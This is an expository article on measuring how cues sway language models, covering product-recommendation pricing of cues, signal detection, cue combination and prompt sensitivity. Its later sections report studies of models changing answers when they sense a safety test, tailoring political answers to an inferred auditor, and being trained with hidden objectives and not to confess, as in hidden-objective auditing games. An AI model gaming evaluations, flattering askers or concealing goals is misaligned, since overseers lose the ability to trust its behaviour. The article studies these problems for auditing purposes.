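When a hint changes a model's answer, the model is taking a shortcut only if it wasn't meant to use the hint. Suppose a model diagnoses patients from chest X-rays, and adding a note from the patient's doctor that suggests pneumonia changes the diagnosis. Before calling this a shortcut, a tester would need to know whether the model was meant to use the note or to judge the X-ray alone.

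Whether a doctor's opinion is an unintended cue depends on the model's task. The opinion is relevant if the hospital asks for the most likely diagnosis, since the doctor has examined the patient, but it is an unintended cue if the hospital wants an independent second reading of the scan. Many published tests include a hint or a label in the prompt without saying what it is for, so a model could reasonably treat it as information that someone included for a reason.

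The tester also needs to know how accurate each source is. Suppose there are only two possible diagnoses, the model is right on 80% of scans without a note, the doctor is right on 60%, and their errors are independent. Only the model is right in 0.8 × 0.4 = 32% of cases, and only the doctor is right in 0.2 × 0.6 = 12%. The doctor is therefore right in 27% of disagreements (12 out of 44), and a model that always deferred would drop from 80% accuracy to 60%. If the doctor were right on 90% of scans, only the model would be right in 8% of cases and only the doctor in 18%. The doctor would then be right in 69% of disagreements, and always deferring would raise the model's accuracy from 80% to 90%.

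A test that contains only wrong notes can't distinguish these situations. The tester should include right and wrong notes in realistic proportions, and compare the model's accuracy with its accuracy on the same scans without notes. Telling the model how often the doctor has been right, and varying that figure, would show whether it takes reliability into account. It should defer less to a doctor with a poor record. If it defers just as much, the case for a shortcut is much stronger.

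The tester also needs repeated runs, to allow for chance switches, and a control note of the same length that suggests no diagnosis.

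## Measuring how strong a cue is in a language model

Most of the tests described so far count how often a model's answer follows a cue. This count can show that a cue influences the model, but it measures the strength of that influence poorly. One problem is that all strong cues score near 100%. If a model follows a cue 99% of the time, it has about a one in four chance of following it in 144 trials in a row, and the cue would then look identical to one the model always follows.

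The other problem is that a model can pick the cued option 50% of the time even when the test has shown nothing about the cue. This happens if the model always picks the first option and the tester puts the cue there in half of the trials. The result will look as if the cue made no difference.

Psychologists avoid the ceiling effect by strengthening the other option until the observer chooses each one half the time, which is the point of subjective equality. To do the same with a language model, a tester needs an opposing factor that can be varied in measured steps, such as price, which works well for a model that recommends products.

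### Pricing a sentence

In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) told models they were shopping assistants and showed them two product cards, each with a name, price, star rating, number of ratings and description. The two products matched on everything that should matter, but one description ended with an extra sentence, such as "Only a few left in stock." The model had to recommend one product by replying "Left" or "Right".

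The researchers then made the product with the extra sentence more expensive than the other, by 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 12, 18 or 26%. The premium at which the model chose it half the time is the cue's *price-equivalent*. This usually lies between two of the tested premiums, so they drew a straight line between the neighbouring points. If the model chose the product in 70% of trials at a 12% premium and in 40% at 18%, the crossing would be at

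12 + 6 × (0.70 − 0.50) / (0.70 − 0.40) = 16%

On a $130 pair of headphones, that cue would be worth about $21.

The researchers used six product pairs in each of two categories, headphones and coffee machines. For each pair at each of the eight premiums, they ran 24 trials, six for each combination of which product had the cue and which came first. Testing one cue in one category therefore took 6 × 8 × 24 = 1,152 trials, and the main audit of seven models took 113,472. The table shows some of the results for GPT-4o, the only model tested with the full set of cues.

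| Extra sentence | Chosen at equal price (headphones) | Worth (headphones) | Worth (coffee machines) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A popular choice | 67% | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Chosen by over 1,000 customers | 70% | 1.3% | 1.8% |
| Best-seller, over 10,000 customers | 100% | 12.9% | 15.0% |
| #1 best-seller, over 100,000 customers | 100% | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| Recommended by audio (or coffee) experts | 100% | 19.8% | 21.6% |
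| Only a few left in stock | 95% | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| Serial number printed on the housing | 99% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| 9 out of 10 buyers keep it (other card: 1 out of 10 returns it) | 72% | 22.3% | Over 26% |

At equal price, GPT-4o chose the cued headphones at least 95% of the time in six conditions, five of which are in the table. Yet those six cues were worth anywhere from 1.6% to 21.4%. The equal-price test fails because, when two products are otherwise the same, even a pointless sentence, such as the one about the serial number, is enough to make the model choose the cued product nearly every time.

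### Controls and missing prices

To check whether a longer description is attractive in itself, Buecheler and colleagues added a dull sentence of similar length to the other card, and the best-seller claim was still worth 10.6%. When both cards had a dull sentence, the difference was worth 0.9%. Most of the best-seller claim's value therefore comes from its meaning. Relevance matters too, since a recommendation from audio experts was worth only 1.9% on a coffee machine.

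Popularity and expert recommendations can be good evidence of quality, and a sensible shopper might pay something for them, so a high price doesn't prove that the model made a mistake. That reasoning can't justify the price in the last row of the table, because a product that nine in ten buyers keep is the same as one that one in ten returns. Other rewordings had no effect on GPT-4o, which showed no preference between "25% of shoppers" and "1 in 4 shoppers", or between a rating of 4.8 out of 5 and one of 9.6 out of 10.

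Controls that work on one model can fail on another. The researchers also tested Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI that returns a probability for each option instead of text. Jev tended to avoid the dull sentence. When the other card had a different dull sentence, Jev chose the headphones with the original one only 32% of the time. As a result, the best-seller claim was worth 16.6% for Jev when compared with the dull sentence, but only 2.0% when compared with no sentence.

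Some cues can't be given an exact price. If the model still chooses the cued product more than half the time at the highest premium, the tester knows only that the cue is worth more than that premium. If the model already avoids the cued product at equal price, the cue is worth zero or less. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the headphones with only a few left in stock 19% of the time, and the tester would have to discount those headphones to measure how negative the cue's value is. Statisticians call such values *censored*. Because they are only limits, treating them as exact numbers in an average or a ranking gives a misleading result.

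### What the price depends on

Besides the strength of the cue, the price depends on how much the model cares about money. In a simple version of the researchers' model, the probability of choosing the cued product at a premium of *g* per cent is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(δ − λ*g*))

where δ is the pull of the cue and λ is the model's price sensitivity. The probability is one half when *g* = δ/λ. With δ = 3 and λ = 0.3, the model chooses the cued product 95% of the time at equal price, and the cue is worth 10%. Halving λ to 0.15 leaves the 95% unchanged but doubles the cue's price to 20%.

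Buecheler and colleagues therefore also offered each model two identical products at different prices, with no cue. When one cost 10% more, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the more expensive one 1% of the time, GPT-4o mini 35% and Amazon's Nova Micro 44%. Nova Micro also still chose the headphones that "9 out of 10 buyers keep" at more than double the price of the alternative, but this reflects its indifference to price more than the strength of the cue.

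The same problem affects comparisons between cues on a single model. Each extra percentage point of premium lowered GPT-4o's log-odds of choosing the more expensive product by about 1.1 with no cue, 0.3 with the best-seller claim and 0.1 with the keep-or-return wording. Part of this drop may come from pooling products whose crossings are far apart. Still, the keep-or-return wording may offset such a high premium partly because price had less effect on GPT-4o's choices in that condition. The researchers say that the equal-price test ranks this cue and scarcity in the wrong order. That is right for a seller, who earns extra money only from the premium a cue can offset, but neither ranking isolates the effect of the sentence itself.

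The order of the cards also affects the measurement. GPT-4o chose the first card in 56.3% of all trials. The scarcity sentence had a price of 6.1% on the first card and 0.9% on the second. Its overall price is 1.6%, where the average of the two curves crosses one half, rather than 3.5%, the average of the two prices. Llama-3.1-8B chose the first card in about 97% of trials, so at equal price it chose the card with the cue close to 50% of the time for nearly every cue, and the researchers left the model out of their comparisons. When they showed the cards as a screenshot, the model they tested always chose the first card at equal price, and they couldn't measure a price for better product photographs.

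A cue's measured strength varies with the wording of the request. Across four phrasings of the same question, the best-seller claim was worth between 10.2% and 17.7% to GPT-4o. The four popularity claims ranked in the same order under all four phrasings, but the best-seller claim and the keep-or-return wording swapped places under one. The researchers recommend trusting rankings and rough bands more than exact percentages. They also picked the strongest of nine cues for each of five pairs and measured it again with fresh trials. It was worth 13.3 points more than the average of the nine, so large differences seem to be repeatable.

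Five of the seven models are from roughly the same generation as GPT-4o. The two Claude models, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, are newer, but neither is among the strongest models of late 2026. The audit is therefore better evidence that the method works than evidence that current shopping agents have these weaknesses.

### How many trials are enough

If a model chooses the cued product with probability *p*, the share observed in *n* independent trials has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Near the crossing, *p* is about one half, so 24 trials at each premium give a standard error of about 0.10. In the worked example, the share falls from 0.70 to 0.40 over six points of premium, so the estimated crossing at 16% has a standard error of about 1.5 points. Pooling six pairs gives the audit 144 trials at each premium, which reduces that error to about 0.6 points.

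These figures cover only the randomness in the model's answers. The claim's effect also varies between products. The best-seller claim was worth between 10.0% and 19.1% for five of the six headphone pairs, and more than 26% for the sixth. If the thresholds of different products have a standard deviation of 5 points, an average over six products has a standard error of about 2 points, however often the tester repeats each question. After enough repeats, a tester should therefore spend the remaining budget on more products. Buecheler and colleagues accounted for the variation between products and gave a 95% interval of 10.9% to 17.1% for the best-seller claim, though they warn that intervals based on six pairs may be too narrow.

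### Weighing text against an image

When two cues are estimates of the same quantity, a tester can compare how the model uses them with the inverse-variance formula from perceptual psychology. *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (Ma, Wang and Fountas, 2025) introduces a benchmark for this called BayesBench. Its four tasks are locating a marker on a line, judging the ratio of two lines, judging the straight-line distance between the ends of a winding path, and estimating how long a conversation lasted from its transcript. In the first three, the model received text, an image or both. The text was a drawing made of typed characters for the line tasks and a written description for the path. The researchers tested nine models, all with reasoning switched off except GPT-5 Mini, which ran at its lowest reasoning setting.

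They used the model's answers to text alone and to images alone to calculate how a well-weighted average of the two should perform, then compared this with the model's answers when it had both. The simpler of their two calculations uses only the variance of the model's answers, which is risky because a model that gave the same number for every image would seem perfectly reliable. The other first uses the true values to correct each set of answers for systematic error, and it also allows for errors that text and image share.

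GPT-5 Mini was almost perfect at the path task with text alone. Its error was 0.01, on a scale where 1 is the error of always answering with the middle of the range. With images alone its error was 0.2, the best of the nine models but 20 times worse than with text. If these errors are treated as standard deviations, the image deserves a weight of only

(1/0.2²) / (1/0.01² + 1/0.2²) = 25 / 10,025 ≈ 0.25%

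Yet the image still affected GPT-5 Mini's answers when it had both the image and the text. Giving the image a weight of even 10% would roughly double the error, from 0.01 to 0.022. A test of accuracy on text alone would not have revealed this weakness.

Llama 4 Maverick, by contrast, did better with both inputs than the formula predicted. This is possible because the formula gives the best weighted average, and a model can combine its inputs in more complicated ways. In these tasks, the text and image described the same stimulus, so the researchers had to infer the weights from how the answers happened to differ. They could measure the image's weight more directly if the image showed a slightly longer path than the text described.

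Ma and colleagues also tested whether models adapt sensibly when conditions change. An observer with poor information should rely more on typical values. They made five changes that should increase this reliance, such as blurring the images, stating the range of recent values, or showing more of the earlier trials. For each change, their *Bayesian Consistency Score* gives zero if the model almost ignores the stimulus. Otherwise, it adds a point if the model's reliance on typical values rises or stays the same, and subtracts one if it falls. Over three tasks, the total can range from −15 to 15.

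GPT-5 Mini scored highest, at about 12, even though it used images poorly on the path task. The score records only the direction of each shift, so a small shift counts as much as a large one. One of the five changes was an instruction to behave like a Bayesian observer, so that part of the score may reflect how well the model follows instructions as much as any tendency to weigh evidence.

### Telling better from more willing

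A cue can change yes-or-no answers in two different ways. Imagine a model that passes or fails essays, and a label saying that an expert wrote the essay. The label might make the model worse at telling good essays from bad ones, or it might just make the model more willing to pass everything. Signal detection theory, another tool from perceptual psychology, separates the two. Let *H* be the share of good essays that the model passes (hits) and *F* the share of bad essays that it passes (false alarms). If *z* converts a share into the matching point on a standard normal curve, then

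*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Here *d*′ is the sensitivity, and the criterion *c* measures response bias. A negative *c* means the model is biased towards "pass". If the model passes 80% of good essays and 20% of bad ones, *d*′ is 1.68 and *c* is 0. If the label raises these shares to 92% and 39%, *d*′ is still 1.68 but *c* falls to −0.56. With equal numbers of good and bad essays, accuracy drops from 80% to about 76%, although the model is as good as before at telling them apart.

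*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows that accuracy can hide a difference in how readily models call a software tool. On a test of when to call one, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had nearly the same balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64. But Gemma rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi called it on most questions, including many where it shouldn't have.

In their own test, the researchers asked models about physical situations, such as whether to use a humidifier in a very dry room or a dangerously wet one. They used a fixed rule to score how much the action would help, from −3 to 3, and fitted a psychometric function to each model's "Yes" answers. The function's slope gives the model's sensitivity, and its crossing point gives the criterion. Most of the 44 open models whose criterion they could measure well were too reluctant to say "Yes".

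Some of that reluctance was only a bias against the word "Yes". The researchers also asked reversed questions, such as whether using the tool would be a mistake, so that "No" meant going ahead. If a model's crossing point is 4 with the normal question and −2 with the reversed one, its real threshold for acting is the average, 1, and its preference for "No" accounts for the other 3 points. In four of 16 models, this preference explained most of the apparent caution. The other 12 were still cautious without it. The crossing points are less reliable for 9 of 21 models, in which "Yes" never reached 50% at any score, because they come from extending the fitted curve beyond the observed answers.

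Signal detection assumes that a tester can shift the criterion without changing the sensitivity. *Represented but misread* (2026) tests this assumption with models that judged whether AI had written a text. Raising the share of AI texts stated in the prompt from 20% to 80% shifted the criterion in 48 of 72 comparisons but changed sensitivity only slightly on average. In the other 24 comparisons, there was nothing to measure because the model gave nearly the same answer to every text.

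Temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are, is a less suitable way to shift the criterion. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) reports 168,000 trials of factual questions on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. A higher temperature changed both the criterion and the measured sensitivity. Measured sensitivity rose even as the models got fewer questions right, because it describes how well an answer's probability separates right answers from wrong ones, and a higher temperature changes which answers the models give. Cacioli's method also needs those probabilities, so it doesn't work on models that return only text, whereas the hit and false-alarm calculation above needs only the answers.

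### Thresholds and scales for images

Response bias can also distort measurements of a model's sensitivity to contrast. Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, showed eight small open models images of faint noise and asked whether there was a pattern. They varied the contrast, fitted a psychometric function for each level of detail, and took the contrast at which the model said "yes" half the time as its threshold. The fitted curve starts at zero, so it assumes that a model never reports a pattern in a blank image. A model that tends to say "yes" will seem more sensitive to contrast than it is. Asking which of two images contains the pattern would largely avoid this problem.

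The thresholds also varied greatly across the 25 wordings tested, especially for the InternVL2.5 models. Some wordings refer to different things, such as "a noise" or "a design", so not all of the variation is inconsistency. In two InternVL3 models, removing detail from photographs hurt recognition most at the levels of detail to which the models were most sensitive. Sensitivity was a useful guide to reliance in these cases, although a model can be sensitive to a cue without relying on it.

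To build a conflict of a known size, a tester must also know how a model's estimates grow with the stimulus. Yang and Chen (2026), in *A Stevens's Power Law Check-up of GPT-5.5's Implicit Reading of Visual Encoding*, measured this using Stevens's law, under which an observer's estimate is proportional to the stimulus raised to some power α. Doubling the stimulus, such as a line's length, doubles the estimate if α is 1 but raises it by only 84% if α is 0.88.

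GPT-5.5 gave a number to a reference image, then gave a second image a number on the same scale. From 576 such pairs, the researchers found that the exponents relating its estimates to the actual values were very close to 1 for length, area and angle, and about 0.88 for lightness. A tester can therefore treat a 10% difference in length as roughly a 10% difference in GPT-5.5's estimate. The exponents were negative for three colour scales because GPT-5.5 seems to have ordered the colours differently from the researchers, for example by giving lighter greys higher numbers. This was not an error, since the images had no legend.

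Models can also place the boundary between two categories in very different positions. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the point of subjective equality between "angular" and "round" was 0.73 for a Qwen model and 0.38 for Gemma 3 on the same scale. A shape at 0.5 would not be ambiguous for either model, so a tester who assumed it was would misjudge the strength of any cue set against it.

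### Do cues add up?

A product page or a conversation usually contains several cues. If their effects add, a tester can measure each cue separately and predict the combined effect, but whether they add depends on the scale. Two cues that each raise the probability of a choice from 50% to 90% can't together raise it to 130%, but if their effects add on the log-odds scale, together they raise it to about 99%.

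Buecheler and colleagues tested whether the strengths of cues add up in GPT-4o, using a popularity claim, a shop assistant's recommendation and a low-stock warning. They used all eight combinations and replaced each missing cue with a dull sentence, so every description had three extra sentences. They detected no interaction between the cues, but the intervals are wide. For popularity and the recommendation, the result is compatible with a combined strength anywhere from 2.6 points less than the sum of their separate strengths to 7.9 points more. For the recommendation and low stock, the range is from 5.9 points less to 14.6 more. Simple addition is a reasonable first guess for these cues, but the experiment could easily have missed a moderate interaction.

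Cues to a user's identity gave a different result in Yan, Wu and Le (2026), *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*. The researchers wrote conversations containing cues to the user's race, gender or age, such as a cultural reference or slang, and then asked the model to recommend five films. They measured the cues' effect by comparing the films' plot summaries with those of films recommended after a neutral conversation. In three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, two kinds of cue together changed the recommendations 28% to 38% less than the sum of their separate effects.

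The way they measured the shift could explain some of this shortfall. Any change to a conversation may change a few films, whether or not it reveals anything about the user. Suppose this effect accounts for a distance of 0.1 and each identity cue adds 0.1. Each cue alone gives a distance of 0.2, for a sum of 0.4, while both together give 0.3. The combined distance is 25% below the sum even though the effects of the cues themselves add perfectly. A list of five films also limits how large the distance can get.

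Yan and colleagues also ran a test that is less open to the first objection. They counted the films associated with particular identities and subtracted the count for the neutral conversation. On this measure, only 3 of 180 comparisons differed reliably from simple addition, all in one model. The evidence that identity cues combine to less than their sum therefore comes mostly from the distance between plot summaries.

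## What outputs alone can and cannot show

The weights, thresholds and other measures in the previous section all come from a model's answers. To draw conclusions about the model from them, an auditor has to assume that the model behaves the same way from one test to the next, that the test doesn't change its behaviour, that the reasons for its choices can be inferred from the choices, and that the auditor thought of the right cue. Psychologists assume much the same about people. An advantage of testing language models is that practice and fatigue don't build up between trials, because a new conversation normally starts with no memory of earlier ones.

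### The same question asked twice

*BiAxisBias* (Gan, Dong and Li, 2026) measured how much the wording of a question affects a model's answer. It asked eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, whether they agreed with each of 200 statements containing stereotypes, wording the question in five equivalent ways. The answer changed at least once for 17.1% of the 1,600 pairs of model and statement. Some of these changes were due to chance. On a subset of the pairs, the answer changed in 6.3% of cases when the identical question was asked three times, even at temperature zero, and in 10.5% when the question was asked in three different wordings. The wording itself therefore accounts for about four percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1 to 7.5.

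Scores for whole models are more stable across wordings than single answers are. Each model's share of stereotyped answers varied by 5 to 14 percentage points across the five wordings, but four of the wordings put the models in almost the same order. An auditor could probably use any of them to find the least biased model, since GPT-OSS 20B came out best every time, but couldn't rely on just any wording to publish a figure for one model, because the figure changes with the wording.

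The type of task had a larger effect on how the models ranked. When Gan and colleagues turned the same statements into four kinds of task, modelled on existing bias tests, 9 of the 28 pairs of models swapped places at least once. Some of these pairs were nearly tied, but chance is an unlikely explanation for five of them. The answer format matters too. When models had to give a choice and an explanation in fixed fields, they made the same choice as in the ordinary format in only 61.2% of comparable cases.

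To find out how many templates an audit needs, the researchers simulated small audits by drawing 200 answers per model from their full data, which covers 18 conditions (types of task, roles, viewpoints and tones of voice) with 20 templates each. They compared each small audit with the average over all 360 templates.

| How the 200 questions are spread | Average error in the bias score (points) | Pairs of models in the wrong order |
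|---|---|---|
| One template | 10.63 | 20.6% |
| 4 conditions | 6.28 | 12.1% |
| 9 conditions | 3.80 | 8.1% |
| 18 conditions | 1.85 | 5.7% |
| At random over all templates | 1.86 | 4.8% |

Spreading the questions across conditions requires nothing extra, and a random draw does about as well as a careful plan. The comparison favours breadth because its target is an average over all 18 conditions. A company that will only use a model in one role, with one prompt, should test that role and prompt.

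Results can also change when the developer trains the model further. *Represented but misread*, by Jochen Laubrock, compares six small open models before and after post-training, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In the authorship task from the previous section, raising the stated share of AI texts from 20% to 80% should shift an ideal observer's log-odds by ln 16, or 2.77. The models shifted by 0.18 to 1.40 before post-training, and five of the six shifted by 3.67 to 10.93 afterwards. Part of the increase arose because the post-trained models generally gave more extreme log-odds. The prompt's wording also affected the result. Naming the human share first instead of the AI share cut the shift in the post-trained Gemma 3 4B from 10.65 to 5.61. A measured cue weight therefore applies only to the model version and prompt tested. Two successive releases of a commercial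 model probably differ less than this, but an outsider would have to repeat the test to find out.

A model's earlier choices in a conversation can influence its later ones. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) adapted a card-sorting test in which the rule changes without warning. Agents had three groups of calendar tools that did the same job, but only one group worked at a time, and which one worked changed unannounced during a 90-turn session. DeepSeek-V4-Pro often committed early to one group. It did well when that group worked, but otherwise tended to keep calling the wrong tools. GPT-5.5 kept trying several groups and usually finished the task. A tester who puts many trials into one conversation may therefore be measuring habits formed in the first few. Unless the tester wants to study those habits, each trial can start in a new conversation to avoid this.

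### Signs of a test

People behave differently when they know someone is studying them, which is why Ernst and Banks checked afterwards whether their observers had noticed the conflicts. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) argue that language models' answers depend on who appears to be asking. They gave political questionnaires to six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, and collected 30,990 responses. The models' answers were closer to those of Democrats on 70–77% of 500 questions that divide American voters.

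The researchers then added one sentence in which the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, and the share fell to 14–43%. When the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat, it rose to 85–93%. On the paper's main measure, which compares whole distributions of answers, the shift to the right was about eight times as large as the shift to the left. The difference is smaller when measured in shares of items, which shifted 28 to 62 points to the right and 10 to 17 points to the left. The models also had less room to move left.

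Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that the asymmetry arises because the models already assume a left-leaning asker. In a separate test, 94% of the models' descriptions of the likely asker named a researcher, pollster or academic. When asked which answer this person wanted to hear, the models picked the Democrat-preferred answer 75% of the time, compared with 87% for an asker identified as progressive and 19% for one identified as conservative.

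This is suggestive, but it doesn't show that the original answers were tailored to anyone. As the researchers acknowledge, a model's account of what the asker wants may have nothing to do with how it chose its answer. The models that started furthest left also moved furthest right (a correlation of 0.80), which the researchers take as a sign of accommodation. But if every model simply adopts the viewpoint the asker states, those that start further left have further to move, whatever produced their starting position.

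In one condition, the asker claimed to be a university researcher auditing AI, and the share of Democratic-leaning items stayed within five points of the original for every model. The models may already respond as if a researcher is asking, so that the claim added no new information, or a researcher's presence may make no difference to their answers. Testing an asker who claims to be an ordinary voter, with no stated party, would help separate these explanations.

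A model that recognises a safety test may refuse more harmful requests than it would in ordinary use. Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, put short notes before 199 harmful and 200 harmless requests, in English and five Indian languages. They tested four open models with 24 to 72 billion parameters and no reasoning. The table shows how much each note raised refusals, in percentage points, compared with no note.

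| Note before the request | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| This conversation is a scored safety evaluation | +13.8 | +3.9 |
| The same information as a machine-style tag | +9.0 | +3.0 |
| A safety team reviews the logs | +7.1 | +1.8 |
| The company logs responses to improve the service | +2.5 | +0.4 |

The note about an evaluation raised refusals of harmful requests in all 24 combinations of model and language. But it also mentioned a red-team review, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, so it may have worked as a warning about the request that followed. Comparing the two notes about logs avoids most of this problem, since neither contains the word "test" or "evaluation". Refusals were still 4.6 points higher on average with the note that mentioned the safety team. However, that note also mentioned usage policies, and a reminder of them could make a model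 stricter whether or not it treats the request as a test.

The experiment also does not show how models behave when nobody tells them they are being tested. Other evidence, cited by Garg and colleagues, suggests that recognizing a test changes models' behavior less than feared. In a 2026 study by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, models that mentioned a test in their reasoning behaved only slightly differently. In a 2025 study, only five of 25 models had a compliance gap of more than 1%.

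In the tool experiment, Ye searched the models' written reasoning for signs that they had recognized the test. None of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 35,095 pieces of reasoning referred to a benchmark, test or experiment, and 37 of MiMo-V2.5's 44,240 did. Remarks that the tools seemed simulated appeared in 0.01% and 0.31%, respectively.

How much such silence counts depends on how often a model that recognised the test would say so. Suppose an auditor thinks it equally likely that a model has recognised the test or hasn't, and that a model which has would mention it in 20% of sessions. One silent session lowers the probability of recognition only from 50% to 44%, while twenty would lower it to about 1%. But if the model never mentions such suspicions, any number of silent sessions leaves the probability at 50%. The auditor doesn't know which kind of model it is. Models often fail to mention hints that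 changed their answers, and training can make such omissions more common. *Represented but misread* also cites work in which one model had an internal representation of being under evaluation even before post-training. Ye's result makes it unlikely that these two models often remark on tests of this kind, but it is much weaker evidence about whether they recognise them.

An auditor can get better evidence by treating signs that a model is being tested as another cue, and adding or removing them while keeping the request the same. The results show whether those signs affect the model's outputs, though the model might still respond to signs the auditor didn't vary.

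### The same answers from different processes

Two models that do no better than chance at judging whether a person or an AI wrote a text may fail for different reasons. One may be unable to tell the difference, while the other has the information but doesn't use it. Their answers alone don't show which is which. Something similar happened with the vision-language models that represented depth correctly but answered based on an object's position in the image.

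The *lens model*, which Egon Brunswik developed in the 1950s, is a framework from perceptual psychology for separating these cases. A judge can't observe the truth directly and has to rely on cues. The model compares how well each cue predicts the truth with how much weight the judge gives it. For example, someone might treat long words as a sign of AI writing when, in the texts at hand, people use more of them than AI does.

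To put numbers on this, a researcher fits two regressions to the same cues, one predicting the truth and one predicting the judge's answers. The correlation between the answers and the truth is then

*r* = *G R*ₑ *R*ₛ + *C* √(1 − *R*ₑ²) √(1 − *R*ₛ²)

*R*ₑ measures how well the cues predict the truth, and *R*ₛ how well they predict the answers. *G* is the correlation between the two sets of predictions, so it is 1 if the judge weights the cues correctly and negative if it weights them backwards. *C* reflects any agreement between answers and truth that the listed cues don't explain. With *R*ₑ = 0.56, *R*ₛ = 0.8 and *C* = 0, the answers of a judge with *G* = 1 have a correlation of 0.45 with the truth. With *G* = −0.58, the correlation is −0.26, although the judge uses the same cues just as consistently.

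Psychologists can only infer how much weight people give each cue from their answers. Laubrock could also look inside the models, so he divided the process into two lenses: how the model represents the text, and how it turns that representation into an answer. The texts were German chat messages, newspaper segments and textbook summaries, each with human and AI versions. Linear probes, the same kind of internal readout as in the depth experiment, predicted from the models' internal states whether a human or an AI wrote each text. The table gives the sensitivity *d*′, where 0 is chance and a negative value means that the model treated human texts as more AI-like than AI texts.

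| Texts | Probes (median) | Qwen3-8B's answers, before → after post-training | Gemma 3 12B's answers, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat messages | 1.35 | −0.68 → −0.80 | −0.36 → −0.81 |
| Newspaper segments | 2.66 | −0.36 → −1.01 | −0.02 → 0.07 |
| Textbook summaries | 3.70 | 0.55 → −0.02 | 1.64 → 0.68 |

The probes did well everywhere, while the answers were often no better than chance, or worse. A reluctance to answer "AI" can't explain the negative values, because it would affect every text equally and leave their order unchanged. The information missing from the answers was also easy to detect. A simple classifier that counted words reached a *d*′ of 1.73 on the chat messages.

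The lens analysis of the chat messages gave *G* values between −0.49 and −0.61 for four of the post-trained models, and 0.37 for OLMo 2. Those four were generally more likely to label a message as AI if it had more long words, adjectives and nouns or was harder to read. But in this collection, the human messages had more long words and adjectives, while the AI messages had more verbs and a wider vocabulary. These results are correlations, and many of the text properties occur together, so the results don't prove which properties caused the answers.

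Post-training lowered the sensitivity of the answers by 0.34 on average. To locate this change, Laubrock gave the same prompt to versions of a model from before and after the first stage of post-training and copied internal states from one version into the other. Halfway through the network, copying the states for the text changed nothing, while copying the states for the question and answer prompt that followed transferred the whole difference. When the Apertus base model received these prompt states from the trained version, its sensitivity on textbook summaries fell from 0.43 to −0.42. The reverse swap raised the trained version's sensitivity from −0.04 to 0.41. In Apertus's lower layers, the text states also carried part of the change, so the training affected more than the final step.

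In a second task, different internal changes produced similar improvements. The models judged whether negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. Probes separated true from false statements perfectly in every base model, but two of the models answered poorly, with a *d*′ of 0.80 for OLMo 2 and −0.88 for Apertus. After fine-tuning on example conversations, *d*′ rose to 3.36 for OLMo 2 and to the highest possible value, 4.54, for Apertus. In OLMo 2, copying the trained model's states for the statement alone transferred 82% of the improvement at layer 12. In Apertus, this never transferred more than 23%, while copying the states after the statement transferred 96% by layer 10. Fine-tuning had mainly changed how OLMo 2 represented the statement and how Apertus used that representation, a difference nobody could have identified from the improved answers alone.

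The negative scores for authorship are also ambiguous. A model might represent AI authorship correctly but report the opposite, or it might apply one rule that works for some kinds of text and fails for others. Laubrock tested the second possibility by adding about 2,000 correctly labelled news articles to OLMo 2's fine-tuning data. Sensitivity rose to 2.18 on newspaper segments and 1.39 on textbook summaries, but fell to −0.58 on chat messages. Word-counting classifiers trained on the news also reversed the labels on the chat messages. The signs of AI writing in news were misleading in chat, so relying on them was a shortcut in the usual sense.

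All of this concerns models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, and the copying experiments on authorship covered only two of them.

Outputs could have revealed more than the models' one-word answers did. In 23 of 36 conditions, a model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts, so a tester who saw only the labels would have learned almost nothing. But putting 16 labelled examples in the prompt, which an outsider can do with any model, reliably improved sensitivity in 8 of 11 conditions on the chat messages. Asking for confidence ratings can also help. In a pilot, Claude Opus 4.6 called few of the AI chat messages AI, but its confidence ratings ranked an AI message above a human one 69% to 90% of the time, depending on the prompt, compared with 50% for guessing. A poor score is therefore a reason to ask the question differently before concluding that the model lacks the information.

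Internal access helps most when it shows that information is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might pander to a user's politics. The only evidence black-box tests can give against this is cases where the model doesn't pander. If no classifier could tell from the model's internal states whether the user was liberal or conservative, that would be stronger evidence that the model can't tailor its answers this way. Finding the information would be much weaker evidence that the model does tailor its answers, as the authorship experiment shows.

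### Cues nobody thought of

A conflict test can show that a pneumonia detector follows a metal token, but only after someone suspects the token. A model that ignores all twenty cues an auditor tests may still depend on a twenty-first. More generally, Casper and colleagues point out that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black box without further assumptions. They recommend also giving auditors "outside-the-box" access, such as the training data and the developer's own test results, because these suggest what to test. In McCoy and colleagues' test of word overlap, for example, counts from the training data helped explain why a model might learn to rely on overlap.

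Researchers have studied the problem by planting a flaw in a model and asking others to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to do whatever it believed the automatic graders used in training would score highly. Four teams then investigated the model without being told about this objective. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found it, and the fourth, which had neither, did not. Because only one team lacked access, and it lacked both the weights and the data, the exercise can't show how much examining the weights helped.

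Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, repeated the idea on a larger scale. They gave each of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and trained it not to confess. The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, then questioned each model and listed ten guesses at its hidden behaviour. The audit succeeded if any guess was right.

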